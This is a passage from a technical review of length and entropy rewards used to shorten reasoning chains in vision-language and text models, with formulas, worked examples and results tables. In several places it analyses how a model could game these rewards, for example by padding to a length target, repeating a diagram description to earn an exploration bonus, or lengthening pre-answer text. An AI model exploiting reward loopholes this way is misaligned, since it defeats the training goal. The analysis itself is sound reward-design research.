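$$L(p)=(1-p)\,L(0)+p\,L(1)$$

where *L*(0) and *L*(1) are the median lengths for questions it never and always solved. If these were 4,000 and 400 tokens, a question it solved half the time would get a chain of about 2,200.

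The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model after this cold start and after reinforcement learning. The last three benchmarks are text-only.

| Benchmark | Accuracy: cold start | Accuracy: after RL | Tokens: cold start | Tokens: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 72.3 | 74.6 | 1,712 | 1,495 |
| MathVerse, vision only | 52.8 | 56.5 | 3,575 | 3,198 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4 | 56.9 | 10,282 | 12,893 |
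| GSM8K | 92.3 | 95.7 | 332 | 279 |
| MATH500 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 3,012 | 2,258 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 17,895 | 22,619 |

Accuracy rose on every benchmark, while responses became shorter on the easier ones and about a quarter longer on the two hardest. This is the intended pattern, but the entropy reward may not be its only cause, because the cold start had already begun to produce it. When the cold-start examples were chosen without regard to length, responses averaged 1,853 tokens on MathVista and 9,123 on OlympiadBench. Matching the examples' length to their difficulty had already made responses shorter on MathVista and longer on OlympiadBench.

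The table also lacks a model trained with ordinary GRPO from the same cold start. The training curves do include one, and its responses were longer than those of the full method. For accuracy, the team reports a fuller comparison over four visual mathematics benchmarks:

| 7-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL before any of this training | 39.4 |
| Cold start | 50.7 |
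| Cold start and GRPO | 53.4 |
| Cold start and GRPO with the loosened KL constraint | 54.7 |
| Cold start and GRPO with the entropy reward | 55.2 |
| Full method | 55.7 |

About 11 of the 16 points gained came from the cold start. Ordinary GRPO added 2.7, and the entropy reward and KL constraint together added another 2.3. Those last gains are plausible but small enough that confirming them would require repeated training runs.

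The cold start also accounts for most of the method's lead over other open VLMs. On the 2025 AIME, *ARES* scored 55.0% after the cold start and 61.7% after the full training, while the other 7-billion-parameter models scored 3.3% or less.

This success contrasts with the harm that Chen and colleagues found when they fine-tuned VLMs on copied chains. One likely reason is that Seed-1.5-VL, the teacher for the visual questions, took the images as input. Another is that the models had enough tokens to finish their long responses, whereas Chen and colleagues cut responses off at 800 tokens.

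### Adaptive Entropy-Sparing penalises late uncertainty

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, penalise only right answers, the opposite of the printed ARES formula. Their experiments are text-only. They first divided a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning chains at high-entropy transition points and removed the final segments. Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four saved 67.4% but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

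These results suggest that late uncertainty is often unnecessary, while earlier uncertainty is more likely to lead somewhere. Adaptive Entropy-Sparing therefore uses the shortest right answer in each GRPO group as a reference, with length *T*ᵣₑ𝒻. In longer right answers, it reduces the advantage of tokens that come after this length and are among the 10% with the highest entropy. Simplified, the rule for those tokens is

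$$\tilde A_{i,t}=A_i-\beta\,\eta_i\,\ln\frac{t}{T_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Here *t* is the token's position and β is 2. Among the longer correct answers, the factor η ranges from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. All other tokens, including every token in a wrong answer, keep their usual advantage.

Suppose three of eight answers are right, with lengths of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. GRPO gives each an advantage of +1.29. These are the values for uncertain tokens in the longest answer:

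| Position | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 500 | +1.29 |
| 1,500 | +0.48 |
| 2,000 | −0.10 |

The penalty thus grows gradually, and only the last uncertain tokens become less likely. Oddly, the scaling of η means that the 1,500-token answer gets no penalty because a longer one exists. If it had been the only longer right answer, η would have been 1.

The method also adapts to difficulty without sorting questions into difficulty groups. If seven of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of only +0.38, and the penalty lowers the advantage of an uncertain token at position 1,500 in the longest answer to −0.43. If all eight are right, the ordinary advantage is zero and only the penalty remains, so the model can still learn to be brief on questions that give ordinary GRPO no training signal.

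On four mathematics benchmarks, training cut the 7-billion-parameter model's responses from 4,712 to 2,510 tokens and raised accuracy from 74.1% to 75.2%. On four harder or less similar benchmarks, length fell from 11,631 to 5,940 tokens and accuracy rose from 45.1% to 47.1%. A method with a uniform length penalty also made responses much shorter, but it reduced accuracy on both sets.

Jiang and colleagues did not compare the entropy rule with ordinary GRPO on the same questions, so the rule may have contributed little to the accuracy gain. Their 12,000-token limit during training could also have shortened responses. Before training, the model averaged more than 13,000 tokens on AIME problems, so some of its longest attempts would have hit the limit.

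In a more informative comparison, the researchers penalised the same number of tokens but chose them at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 88.5%, compared with 91.7% for the full method, although responses were shorter (1,734 tokens against 2,103). The choice of tokens therefore matters, but the experiment does not separate the effect of their entropy from the effect of their position. That would require a version that penalises all tokens after the reference length, whatever their entropy.

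The shortest correct response is also an imperfect reference, because it may omit a useful check or be right by luck. Adaptive Entropy-Sparing also does not address padding that the model writes with confidence. In the redundant triangle chain from the first section, the model might have almost no uncertainty as it repeats that the angles add up to 180°, in which case the method would leave those sentences alone.

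### ENTRA measures repetition with a different entropy

Confident repetition is the target of a second text-only method, which Cai, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ENTRA*, tested on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Although the method uses the word "entropy", it does not measure how uncertain the model is about the next token. It measures how varied the finished text is. If *p*(*v*) is the share of the text that consists of token *v*, the reward is

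$$r=\frac{-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)}{\ln(|T|-k)}$$

The sum leaves out *k* tokens the method classifies as important. The denominator is the highest entropy the remaining text could have, which occurs when every token is different.

This reward penalises repetition. Leaving aside the important tokens, a text of 100 tokens in which 50 different words each appear twice earns ln 50/ln 100, or 0.85. If the model repeats the whole text, the proportions stay the same but the length doubles, so the reward falls to ln 50/ln 200, or 0.74.

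The reward also favours short texts, because longer ones reuse words such as "the" and "is". The reward as printed has no term for correctness, so a wrong answer of a few unrepeated words would score 1. The models still kept their accuracy, perhaps because they trained for only 200 steps on 1,000 questions in each language. The larger model's responses became 38% shorter on English tests and 54% shorter on Chinese ones, with slight gains in accuracy. The smaller model lost 0.5% of its accuracy in English.

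The importance score is meant to protect useful tokens. It adds the logarithm of a token's probability to λ times the average attention that the token receives from later tokens. The 20% of tokens with the highest scores are exempt. Cai and colleagues give λ as both 2 and 0.0001, but for most tokens the probability term would dominate with either value, because average attention to one token in a 1,000-token text is around 0.001. A sentence that a model repeats word for word is highly predictable, so its tokens can score high enough to be exempt even though they are redundant.

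Cai and colleagues also judge their method with a new measure, Compression Effectiveness. It multiplies the reduction in length by

$$\frac{\hat T\,(T-\hat T)}{T^2}$$

where *T* is the length of the reasoning and *T̂* is the position at which the right answer first appears. The measure is highest when the answer appears halfway through, and it is zero for a model that stops as soon as it finds the answer. It therefore rewards a model for writing as much after the answer as before it. The plain figures for length and accuracy are better evidence that the method works.

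### How position and difficulty narrow the disagreement

Differences in where uncertain tokens occur explain part of the disagreement about them. An uncertain token can lead a model to an answer it hasn't found yet, but once the model has the answer, the token is more likely to start another check of something already settled. Models take longer to find the answers to hard questions, so more of their uncertain tokens come before that point. This would explain why uncertain tokens accompanied success on hard questions and failure on easy ones in *ARES*, and why Jiang and colleagues could remove the last segment with almost no loss.

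However, position and difficulty are only approximate guides. When Jiang and colleagues removed four segments, the score fell by 8.6 points, which shows that some later passages were still needed. The length of the shortest right answer is also a crude estimate of how much reasoning another answer requires, because the two may use different methods. Dynamic Rollout Editing, from Wei and colleagues, instead looks for the answer within each chain, but this requires many extra checks.

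In a VLM, uncertainty can also come from misreading the image, and neither position nor difficulty reveals this. If a blurred label makes the model fail seven times out of eight, *ARES* classifies the question as hard and encourages more uncertain tokens, when the model may only need to look at the label again. Neither text-only method addresses this. Visual Information Gain (see "Penalties aimed at repetition and at text that ignores the image") takes the image into account more directly.

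## Length penalties and rewards that adapt to the question

A length penalty is simpler than an entropy reward because it only counts tokens. It can shorten reasoning chains a lot with little loss of accuracy, but it penalizes a sentence describing the diagram as much as an equally long one that repeats the answer. Newer methods therefore vary the penalty with the question, or teach the model to skip reasoning on some questions.

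### Three basic length rewards

The simplest length penalty is a hard limit. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, trained text-only models with GRPO and cut off each rollout after *L* tokens before checking the answer:

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens contain a correct final answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a limit of 2,000 tokens, correct responses of 300 and 1,900 tokens both score 1, but one that needs 2,100 scores 0 because it is cut off before the final answer. If the limit is far below the model's usual length, every rollout can score 0, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Hou and colleagues got their shortest reasoning chains by lowering the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000.

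The second form puts a target length in the prompt. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each question, with a random target *n*\* between 100 and 4,000. For a response of *n* tokens from their text-only model, the reward is

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{right}]-\alpha\,|n^*-n|$$

With α = 0.0003, a right answer of 400 tokens to a 1,000-token target scores 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum:

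$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{right}]\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha(n^*-n)+0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

In the maximum-length version, a correct answer exactly at the maximum scores 0.5, and shorter correct answers score more. Developers of larger models have adopted both versions. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact target, then about 100 with the maximum, using targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

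The third form compares each response with the others in its GRPO group. It comes from Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, write it as

$$R_i=\mathbf{1}[\text{right}]+\beta\,\ell_i,\qquad \lambda_i=0.5-\frac{n_i-n_{\min}}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}}$$

The length score ℓ equals λ for a right answer and the smaller of λ and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer never gains by being short. Suppose a group has three right answers of 200, 600 and 1,000 tokens and a wrong one of 300. This table shows the effect on the GRPO advantages when β is 1:

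| Response | Length score | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage without length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.34 | +0.58 |
| Right, 600 tokens | 0 | 1.0 | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.45 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | 0 | 0 | −1.34 | −1.73 |

The longest right answer now has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely even though it solved the problem.

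### What a hard limit removes

These are the results of the staged limit in *ThinkPrune*, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Text-only model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8 | 57.4 | 10,355 | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7 | 63.2 | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6 | 82.4 | 8,763 | 4,494 |

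The first model had learned only by copying R1's reasoning chains, so its small gain may come from reinforcement learning in general. The other two had already been through reinforcement learning, and both lost accuracy. Hou and colleagues allowed for some loss by choosing the checkpoint with the shortest outputs among those whose accuracy on validation problems was within 10% of the original model's.

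The models did not learn to obey the limit exactly. After training with a single 2,000-token limit, the first model still averaged 7,574 tokens on AIME problems when allowed up to 32,768. It had learned to write less in general, but it still wrote more on hard problems.

Much of the text that disappeared looks redundant. In the first model's answers to MATH-500, phrases expressing hesitation and self-correction became much rarer per 1,000 tokens, checking phrases became slightly rarer, and calculation phrases became slightly more common. GPT-4o also labelled the steps by purpose, and the share spent on reassessing the solution or presenting the answer fell. Neither measure separates useful checks from empty ones, so some of the lost accuracy could come from removing checks the models needed.

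### How a model can meet a length target without reasoning better

A hard limit doesn't discourage padding in a response that already fits within it. The redundant triangle chain from the first section is far shorter than 2,000 tokens, so it would keep its full reward.

An exact target can encourage padding. If the model can find the angle in 20 tokens but the prompt asks for 100, each token of restatement up to the target adds 0.0003 to the reward. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that their formula pushes the model towards the target even when fewer tokens would be enough. In an extreme case, with a target of 4,000 tokens, a right answer of 100 tokens scores −0.17, while a wrong answer of exactly 4,000 tokens scores 0. L1-Max never scores a right answer below a wrong one, because wrong answers always score 0 and right ones score at least 0.

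The group-relative penalty has a different weakness. It always penalizes the longest response, even if that response is barely longer than the others. If all the answers are right and range from 990 to 1,000 tokens, the shortest scores 0.5 and the longest −0.5, just as if they ranged from 200 to 1,000. Training therefore keeps pushing the model to write less after the padding is gone, and the model may start to drop steps it needs, such as reading the diagram.

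All three rewards depend only on the answer and the token count, so none penalises a misread diagram or a copied answer. The section "Whether shorter or revised chains are more faithful" covers the measured effects on faithfulness, and "Penalties aimed at repetition and at text that ignores the image" compares L1 and ThinkPrune with plain GRPO on VLMs.

### FAST: length and accuracy in a VLM

Xiao and colleagues first tested how much response length matters in VLMs. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K with one of two extra rewards for right answers. The first, *L*/*L*ₘₐₓ, favoured long responses, and the second, 1 − *L*/*L*ₘₐₓ, favoured short ones. Accuracy changed only a little even though length changed greatly. On these problems, much of the text that the first reward produced was probably padding. The pilot used a single dataset of school geometry, where few problems need a long solution.

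FAST (for "fast-slow thinking") encourages short answers to most questions and longer ones to the most complex. It first estimates a question's difficulty as 1 − *c*/*k*, where *c* is the number of correct answers in *k* attempts (rollouts) by the model. A question that the model solves in two of eight attempts has a difficulty of 0.75.

FAST then multiplies difficulty by a measure of image complexity, which combines the entropy of the image's texture with the entropy of an image classifier's predictions about what the picture shows. The texture entropy is calculated from how often pairs of grey levels occur near each other. The printed formula puts a minus sign before both entropies, which would make busy images count as simple, but the paper's explanation makes clear that higher entropy should mean higher complexity.

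Image complexity may be a poor measure of how much reasoning a question needs. A line drawing of a triangle has little texture, but a question about it can require several steps, while a question about a crowded street photograph may require very little reasoning. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the combined measure with difficulty alone, so we don't know how much the image part contributes.

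The length reward depends on whether a question falls below a complexity threshold, set so that about 80% of each batch does. With *L* for the length of a response and *L*ₐᵥ for the average length in the batch, it is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{L}{L_{\mathrm{av}}} & \text{below the threshold and right}\\[4pt] \min\!\left(\dfrac{L}{L_{\mathrm{av}}}-1,\ 1\right) & \text{at or above the threshold and wrong}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

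The total reward is the sum of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for the required format, and half of *r*ₜ. If the average length is 400 tokens, a right answer to a simple question gains 0.25 at 200 tokens and loses 0.25 at 600. A wrong answer to a complex question gains 0.25 at 600 tokens and 0.5 at 800 or more.

Rewarding long wrong answers is meant to encourage exploration, but a model could earn the reward without exploring, for example by describing the same diagram twice. When all eight rollouts for a complex question are wrong but follow the format, their rewards differ only because of length, so the update favours longer responses.

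FAST also varies the strength of the KL term with difficulty:

$$\beta_d=0.001+0.029\,(1-\text{difficulty})$$

A question that the model solves in two of eight attempts gets a β of about 0.008, and one that it solves in six gets about 0.023. Another pilot on Geometry3K motivated the smaller β for harder questions. Accuracy on hard questions was 16.9% with no KL term and 6.9% with a β of 0.05. The β of 0.05 did better on easy questions (79.6% against 75.8%) and on MM-Vet, a general benchmark (69.2 against 65.9).

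The last part of the method is the order of the training questions. Xiao and colleagues narrowed about 500,000 questions to 18,000, leaving out those the model always or never solved. They skipped easy questions in the first half of training and hard ones in the second half.

### What FAST achieved

On Geometry3K, FAST was both shorter and more accurate than its starting model and R1-OneVision, a VLM that copied example chains before reinforcement learning:

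| Questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | R1-OneVision | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72.7% in 318 tokens | 69.5% in 623 | 78.2% in 189 |
| Medium | 33.9% in 406 | 40.4% in 661 | 49.2% in 220 |
| Hard | 5.5% in 412 | 10.2% in 835 | 12.3% in 304 |

FAST's training data included this dataset's training split, however, so the accuracy figures partly reflect training on similar problems. A pilot run using GRPO on Geometry3K with a fixed β of 0.01 reached 47.1% on the whole test set, slightly above FAST's 46.4%. The table is stronger evidence that a VLM can solve these problems with short reasoning than that adapting the length improves accuracy.

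Results on seven other benchmarks are more convincing. FAST averaged 56.8% in 187 tokens, compared with 51.6% in 573 tokens for R1-OneVision. MM-R1, trained with reinforcement learning alone, came closer, at 55.6% in 279 tokens.

Xiao and colleagues also trained the same VLM with three length rewards from work on language models, changing only the reward. DAST, one of these, sets a token budget from the model's success rate. The cosine reward favours short right answers and long wrong ones. These are averages over five benchmarks:

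| Length reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.8 | 290 |
| Group-relative, from Kimi k1.5 | 55.7 | 75 |
| DAST | 56.7 | 157 |
| Cosine | 57.8 | 298 |
| FAST | 59.0 | 162 |

The group-relative penalty reduced responses to about 75 tokens, and the model still did better than before training. A model of this size evidently needs very little written reasoning on these benchmarks. But FAST's lead of 3.3 points suggests that the strictest penalty also removed some useful text, especially on MathVision, the hardest of the five, where the gap was 4.7 points.

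Changing the complexity threshold gives the clearest evidence about rewarding length. The accuracy figures are averages over MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse:

| Share of questions with the reward for brevity | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.0 | 141 |
| 80% (FAST) | 51.7 | 176 |
| 50% | 51.5 | 241 |
| None | 47.6 | 486 |

In the last row, training rewarded long wrong answers on every question and never rewarded short right ones. Responses were almost three times as long as FAST's, and accuracy was 4.1 points lower. Moving from 80% to 50% added 65 tokens without improving accuracy, so most of the added text was probably unnecessary too.

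FAST's brevity comes from the order of training as well as the length reward. When the researchers reversed that order, skipping hard questions first and easy ones later, responses averaged 266 tokens instead of 176, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Training on the unfiltered 180,000 questions lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Removing the length reward lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points but increased responses to 302 tokens, a larger effect on length than the choice of questions had.

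### Choosing whether to reason at all

A model that answers directly saves more tokens than one that reasons briefly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Think or Not?*, tested a 3-billion-parameter VLM on operating a mobile phone and found that 52.1% of its answers were right with or without a reasoning chain. Another 14.5% were right only without one. When told to skip reasoning on simple questions, the model still wrote full chains.

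They therefore taught the model to skip reasoning during the cold start. The model received each training question with its correct answer and wrote a short explanation of how to reach that answer. A program then blanked out a random half of these explanations. After fine-tuning on this data, the model sometimes reasoned and sometimes answered directly, so ordinary GRPO could compare the two approaches on the same question.

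| Test | Starting model | GRPO | Think or Not |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (counting objects), 3B | 64.0% in 306 tokens | 93.5% in 227 | 98.5% in 28 |
| GeoQA (school geometry), 3B | 36% in 924 | 37% in 272 | 51% in 96 |
| GeoQA, 7B | 38% in 939 | 44% in 1,069 | 61% in 112 |

The reward had no term for length, but blank chains can still become more common if they lead to correct answers more often, and length normalisation can also favour short correct answers. The accuracy gains are harder to attribute because, on CLEVR and GeoQA, the GRPO models apparently had no cold start, while the Think or Not models had first trained on explanations for the same kinds of question. A fairer comparison would give both models this training but leave out the blanks for one of them.

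The explanations are also questionable examples of reasoning, because the model knew the answer when it wrote them and could produce a plausible justification without solving the problem. Imitating them could teach the model pseudo-reasoning for the questions where it decides to write a chain.

Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, add a middle option in which the model describes the relevant parts of the image and then answers. In a sample of 1,000 questions, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking could answer 36.7% correctly without the reasoning part of its chain, and 32.1% with neither a description nor reasoning. Their method, AVR, first fine-tunes a model on all three formats: full reasoning, description only and direct answer. Reinforcement learning then gives each format *k* a bonus *f*ₖ, which is larger for shorter formats:

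$$r_{\mathrm{format}}=\begin{cases}1+f_k & \text{right}\\ -f_k & \text{wrong}\end{cases}$$

If the model is right with probability *p*, its expected reward is *p* + *f*ₖ(2*p* − 1). The bonus therefore favours short formats only on questions that the model gets right more than half the time. Its size also determines how much accuracy the model can lose by answering briefly and still earn more reward. For example, suppose the bonus is 0.2 for a direct answer and 0 for full reasoning. A direct answer that is right 80% of the time then earns 0.92 on average, while full reasoning that is right 90% of the time earns 0.90.

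Two further terms adjust this reward. The first favours formats that are rare within the group, so that the model doesn't settle on a single format too early. This term fades out during training. The second multiplies the reward by *L*/*n* when a response's length, *n* tokens, exceeds a tolerance *L*.

The 8-billion-parameter AVR model averaged 64.4% over seven benchmarks with about 290 tokens per response, while the Thinking version of the same Qwen model averaged 64.0% with about 1,246. AVR averaged 33 tokens on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, and 640 on MathVision, so its response length varied sensibly with the task.

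But the Thinking model's scores look too low. Its 51.3% on MathVista is well below the 68.2% that Xiao and colleagues list for the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Different prompts, different scoring or a token limit that cut off long chains could explain this. If Huang and colleagues used a tight limit, the comparison would favour AVR, because its responses would rarely reach the limit.

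### L2T: visual tokens and text tokens

*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents L2T, a model developed from Qwen2.5-VL that also chooses the form of its reasoning. Some VLMs can call tools that crop or enlarge an image. L2T's training converts the resulting pictures into a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens, which the model learns to generate itself as part of its reasoning. A small reward encourages it to use visual tokens on questions labelled as visual and text on questions labelled as reasoning. The labels come from the dataset and from keywords in the question.

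A second reward adjusts length. For two rollouts *i* and *j* of the same question, Δ*R* is the difference in reward and Δ*L* is the scaled difference in length. The comparison score is

$$\Phi_{ij}=\begin{cases}\Delta R_{ij}-\beta\,\Delta L_{ij} & \text{easy question, both successful}\\ \Delta R_{ij}+\beta'\max(0,\Delta L_{ij}) & \text{hard question, only } i \text{ successful}\\ \Delta R_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

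Averaging these scores over the other rollouts and normalising them gives the advantage. On easy questions, a short successful response scores higher than a long one. On hard questions, a successful response gets a bonus for being longer than a failed one. Unlike FAST, L2T never rewards a wrong answer for its length.

L2T measures a question's difficulty by the share of rollouts that succeed, but a rollout succeeds only if it earns close to the full reward, including the part for using the expected kind of token. A right answer that earns half of that part would score 0.95 and could count as a failure. If the model reasons in an unexpected form, L2T could therefore treat an easy question as hard and favour longer responses to it.

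The length reward had a modest effect. Removing it increased the average chain from 207 to 235 tokens on visual tasks and from 416 to 470 on reasoning tasks, and lowered average accuracy from 63.9 to 63.7. Removing the reward for the kind of token lengthened chains more, to 293 and 547 tokens, with an average accuracy of 63.8.

That second reward only slightly increased the model's use of the image. On visual tasks, the share of visual tokens rose from 21.9% to 31.8%, almost entirely because the chains shrank from 293 to 207 tokens. The number of visual tokens rose only from about 64 to about 66.

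### A penalty based on human difficulty labels

FAST and L2T estimate difficulty from the model's success rate, which changes during training. *MARS* (Yue, Wu and Zhao, 2026) used human labels instead. Two annotators marked each of about 36,000 questions as easy, medium or hard, and a third settled disagreements. A question was easy if answering it required only a little explicit information from the image, and hard if answering it required many steps and specialist knowledge.

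Their model, MARS, starts from MiMo-VL-7B-RL, an open reasoning VLM. It first learns to fill in missing steps in example chains, and then to state a question's difficulty and skip the chain if the question is easy. The last stage uses IB-GRPO, a version of GRPO with the reward

$$R=\text{accuracy}-\lambda\max(0,\,n-T)$$

where *n* is the number of tokens, and λ and *T* depend on the label:

| Label | Free tokens (*T*) | Penalty per extra token (λ) | Length at which a right answer scores 0 |
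|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 0.03 | 65 |
| Medium | 512 | 0.001 | 1,512 |
| Hard | 1,024 | 0.0005 | 3,024 |

The penalty on easy questions is so severe that a right answer of 70 tokens scores −0.14, below the 0 given to a wrong answer of 20 tokens. If an annotator labels a question as easy but the model has trouble reading the image, training therefore favours a short wrong answer over a longer right one.

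IB-GRPO also adds token entropy to the loss, which pushes the model to be more certain at every position. This is the opposite of the *ARES* reward for uncertainty on hard questions. Yue, Wu and Zhao justify the term with the information bottleneck principle, under which a chain should keep only what the answer needs from the input. Formally, this means reducing the mutual information between the chain, *Z*, and the input, *X*:

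$$I(Z;X)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid X)$$

The entropy term lowers *H*(*Z* | *X*), the uncertainty of the chain for a given input, which on its own raises the mutual information. The term may still shorten responses, because it sums entropy over all tokens and longer responses have more of them. But the principle does not explain why the entropy term would remove irrelevant detail.

On SciChart, a set of questions about scientific charts, MARS cut responses from 980 to 96 tokens, and accuracy rose from 41.8% to 42.3%. Responses to questions about the position of a peak fell from 2,302 to 107 tokens, and accuracy on them fell by 0.4 points. Accuracy fell most, by 1.6 points, on the hardest type of question, which asks for the width of a peak at half its height.

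Much of the shortening came before reinforcement learning. After the two fine-tuning stages, responses averaged 219 tokens and accuracy was 40.7%. Ordinary GRPO then raised accuracy to 41.7% but lengthened responses to 257 tokens, while IB-GRPO reached 42.3% with responses of 96 tokens. Yue and colleagues credit both the length penalty and the entropy term for the difference but did not test them separately.

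### Trimming at inference

Developers can also shorten chains without training, by restricting a finished model during generation. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* compares two such restrictions on MMMU. One sets the probability of words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" to zero. The other removes the tag that opens the reasoning, so the model answers directly.

| Skywork-R1V3 | Accuracy | Average tokens |
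|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 76.0 | 1,272 |
| "Wait" and similar words banned | 74.1 | 1,040 |
| No reasoning | 68.9 | 263 |

Banning the words blocked both useful and empty reflection, but the model could still check its work using other words. Answering directly kept about 90% of the accuracy with a fifth of the tokens, so this model did not need a long chain of reasoning for most MMMU questions.

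The 1,024-token cap mentioned earlier scored 61.6%, worse than no reasoning, and even a cap of about 2,000 tokens scored only 67.7%. This is probably because a capped chain can stop before reaching an answer, even if all its steps so far are right, while a direct response always gives one.

Suppose that 70% of chains finish within 1,024 tokens and 88% of those are correct. If unfinished chains count as wrong, accuracy is 0.70 × 0.88, or 61.6%. This split is invented, but the 14.4-point drop from the full score means that the cap reduced the number of correct answers by about 130 out of 900 questions. Some chains must be very long, since raising the cap from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens still added 0.8 points.

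Forcing a model to answer at the token limit avoids empty responses but can still cut off its reasoning. In one example from Hou and colleagues, a model with 2,000 thinking tokens used 453 to understand the problem and ran out before it found its mistake. After *ThinkPrune* training, it needed only 166 tokens to understand the problem, and it solved it. On MATH-500, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model matched the original's accuracy under forced stopping with about half as many thinking tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck also report that L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than forced stopping at 512 and 1,024 tokens.

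These comparisons are text-only, but MARS shows the same pattern in a VLM. As Yue and colleagues tightened the cap on thinking, MiMo-VL-7B-RL's accuracy fell from 41.8% to 33.4%. MARS lost only 1.4 points under a 500-token cap, because most of its responses were already much shorter.

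## Penalties aimed at repetition and at text that ignores the image

Some newer rewards depend on what a passage contributes rather than its length. They penalise text that resembles nearby passages, text that comes after the answer, or text the model could have written without the image. The first two penalties come from work on text-only models and the third from work on VLMs. None of them measures usefulness directly, so each can penalise a step that the answer needs.

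### Repetition before the answer and padding after it

*Reconsidering Overthinking* (Zhen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) divides a text-only model's chain after the first sentence that contains the correct answer, which is close to the point that Wei and colleagues call answer emergence. Everything after that sentence is external redundancy, measured as a share, *E*, of the whole response. In the redundant triangle chain from the first section, the answer of 70° appears in the first of three sentences of similar length, so *E* is about two thirds.

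Internal redundancy is repetition in the part of the chain before the answer. To measure it, a program divides this part into overlapping windows of sentences, and an embedding model turns each window into a vector, with similar texts getting similar vectors. The score, *S*, is the average cosine similarity between neighbouring windows. A high score suggests that the reasoning is making little progress. On small samples from three benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1's chains scored higher than solutions written by people or by GPT-4o.

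The reward combines the two measures:

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{right}]\cdot\big(1-\sigma(20(S-0.7))\big)\cdot(1-E),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The middle factor is 0.98 when *S* is 0.5, 0.5 when *S* is 0.7, and 0.02 when *S* is 0.9. This soft threshold allows for the similarity between consecutive steps in any coherent argument.

On MATH500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model started with an average *S* of 0.775 and *E* of 0.552. A right answer with those values gets a reward of 0.18 × 0.45, or 0.08. After training, the averages were 0.510 and 0.079, and a right answer with those values gets 0.90. Suppose a GRPO group contains two concise right answers with rewards of 0.90 each, a padded right answer with 0.08 and a wrong answer with 0. Their advantages are +1.00, +1.00, −0.91 and −1.09, so training discourages the padded right answer almost as strongly as the wrong one.

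Both penalties apply only to right answers, and every wrong answer scores 0. If wrong answers earned reward for being short, the model could raise its score by giving up early. The restriction is also practical, because a response that never contains the correct answer has no point at which to divide it.

Other text-only methods handle wrong answers differently. *APR* (2026) looks for the point where the model's answer stops changing, whether or not that answer is right. This applies to every response, but it could teach a model to stop checking a wrong answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) penalizes every token in a wrong answer equally and scores individual steps only when the answer is right. It compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one, so it can catch a restatement that comes much later.

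### Which text a model can afford to lose

The dual penalty removed text that a hard length limit had left in place. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter text-only model on MATH500, with both redundancy measures multiplied by 100:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Similarity before the answer | Share after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.2 | 2,836 | 78.1 | 51.6 |
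| ThinkPrune | 89.7 | 1,683 | 77.9 | 36.1 |
| Dual penalty | 89.8 | 1,200 | 58.7 | 6.1 |

The method should do well on the two measures it trains on, so accuracy and length are more independent evidence. Across three mathematics benchmarks, both model sizes produced chains about 40% shorter. The smaller model's accuracy rose on all three, most on the 2024 AIME (from 28.5 to 34.0). The larger model's accuracy fell by up to 1.4 points on two benchmarks and rose by 0.9 on the third. Zhen and colleagues did not include ordinary GRPO in this comparison, so reinforcement learning in general may explain the smaller model's gains.

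The similarity penalty also seems to have had little effect on the hardest problems. On AIME, chains became about 30% shorter, but the similarity score before the answer barely changed for either model.

With only the penalty on text after the answer, responses first shrank and then grew again. The penalty depends on the external share, the fraction of the response that comes after the answer, which a model can also reduce by writing more before the answer. A 400-token solution followed by 100 tokens of checking has an external share of 20%, but stretching the solution to 900 tokens lowers the share to 10%. Adding the similarity penalty prevented this regrowth.

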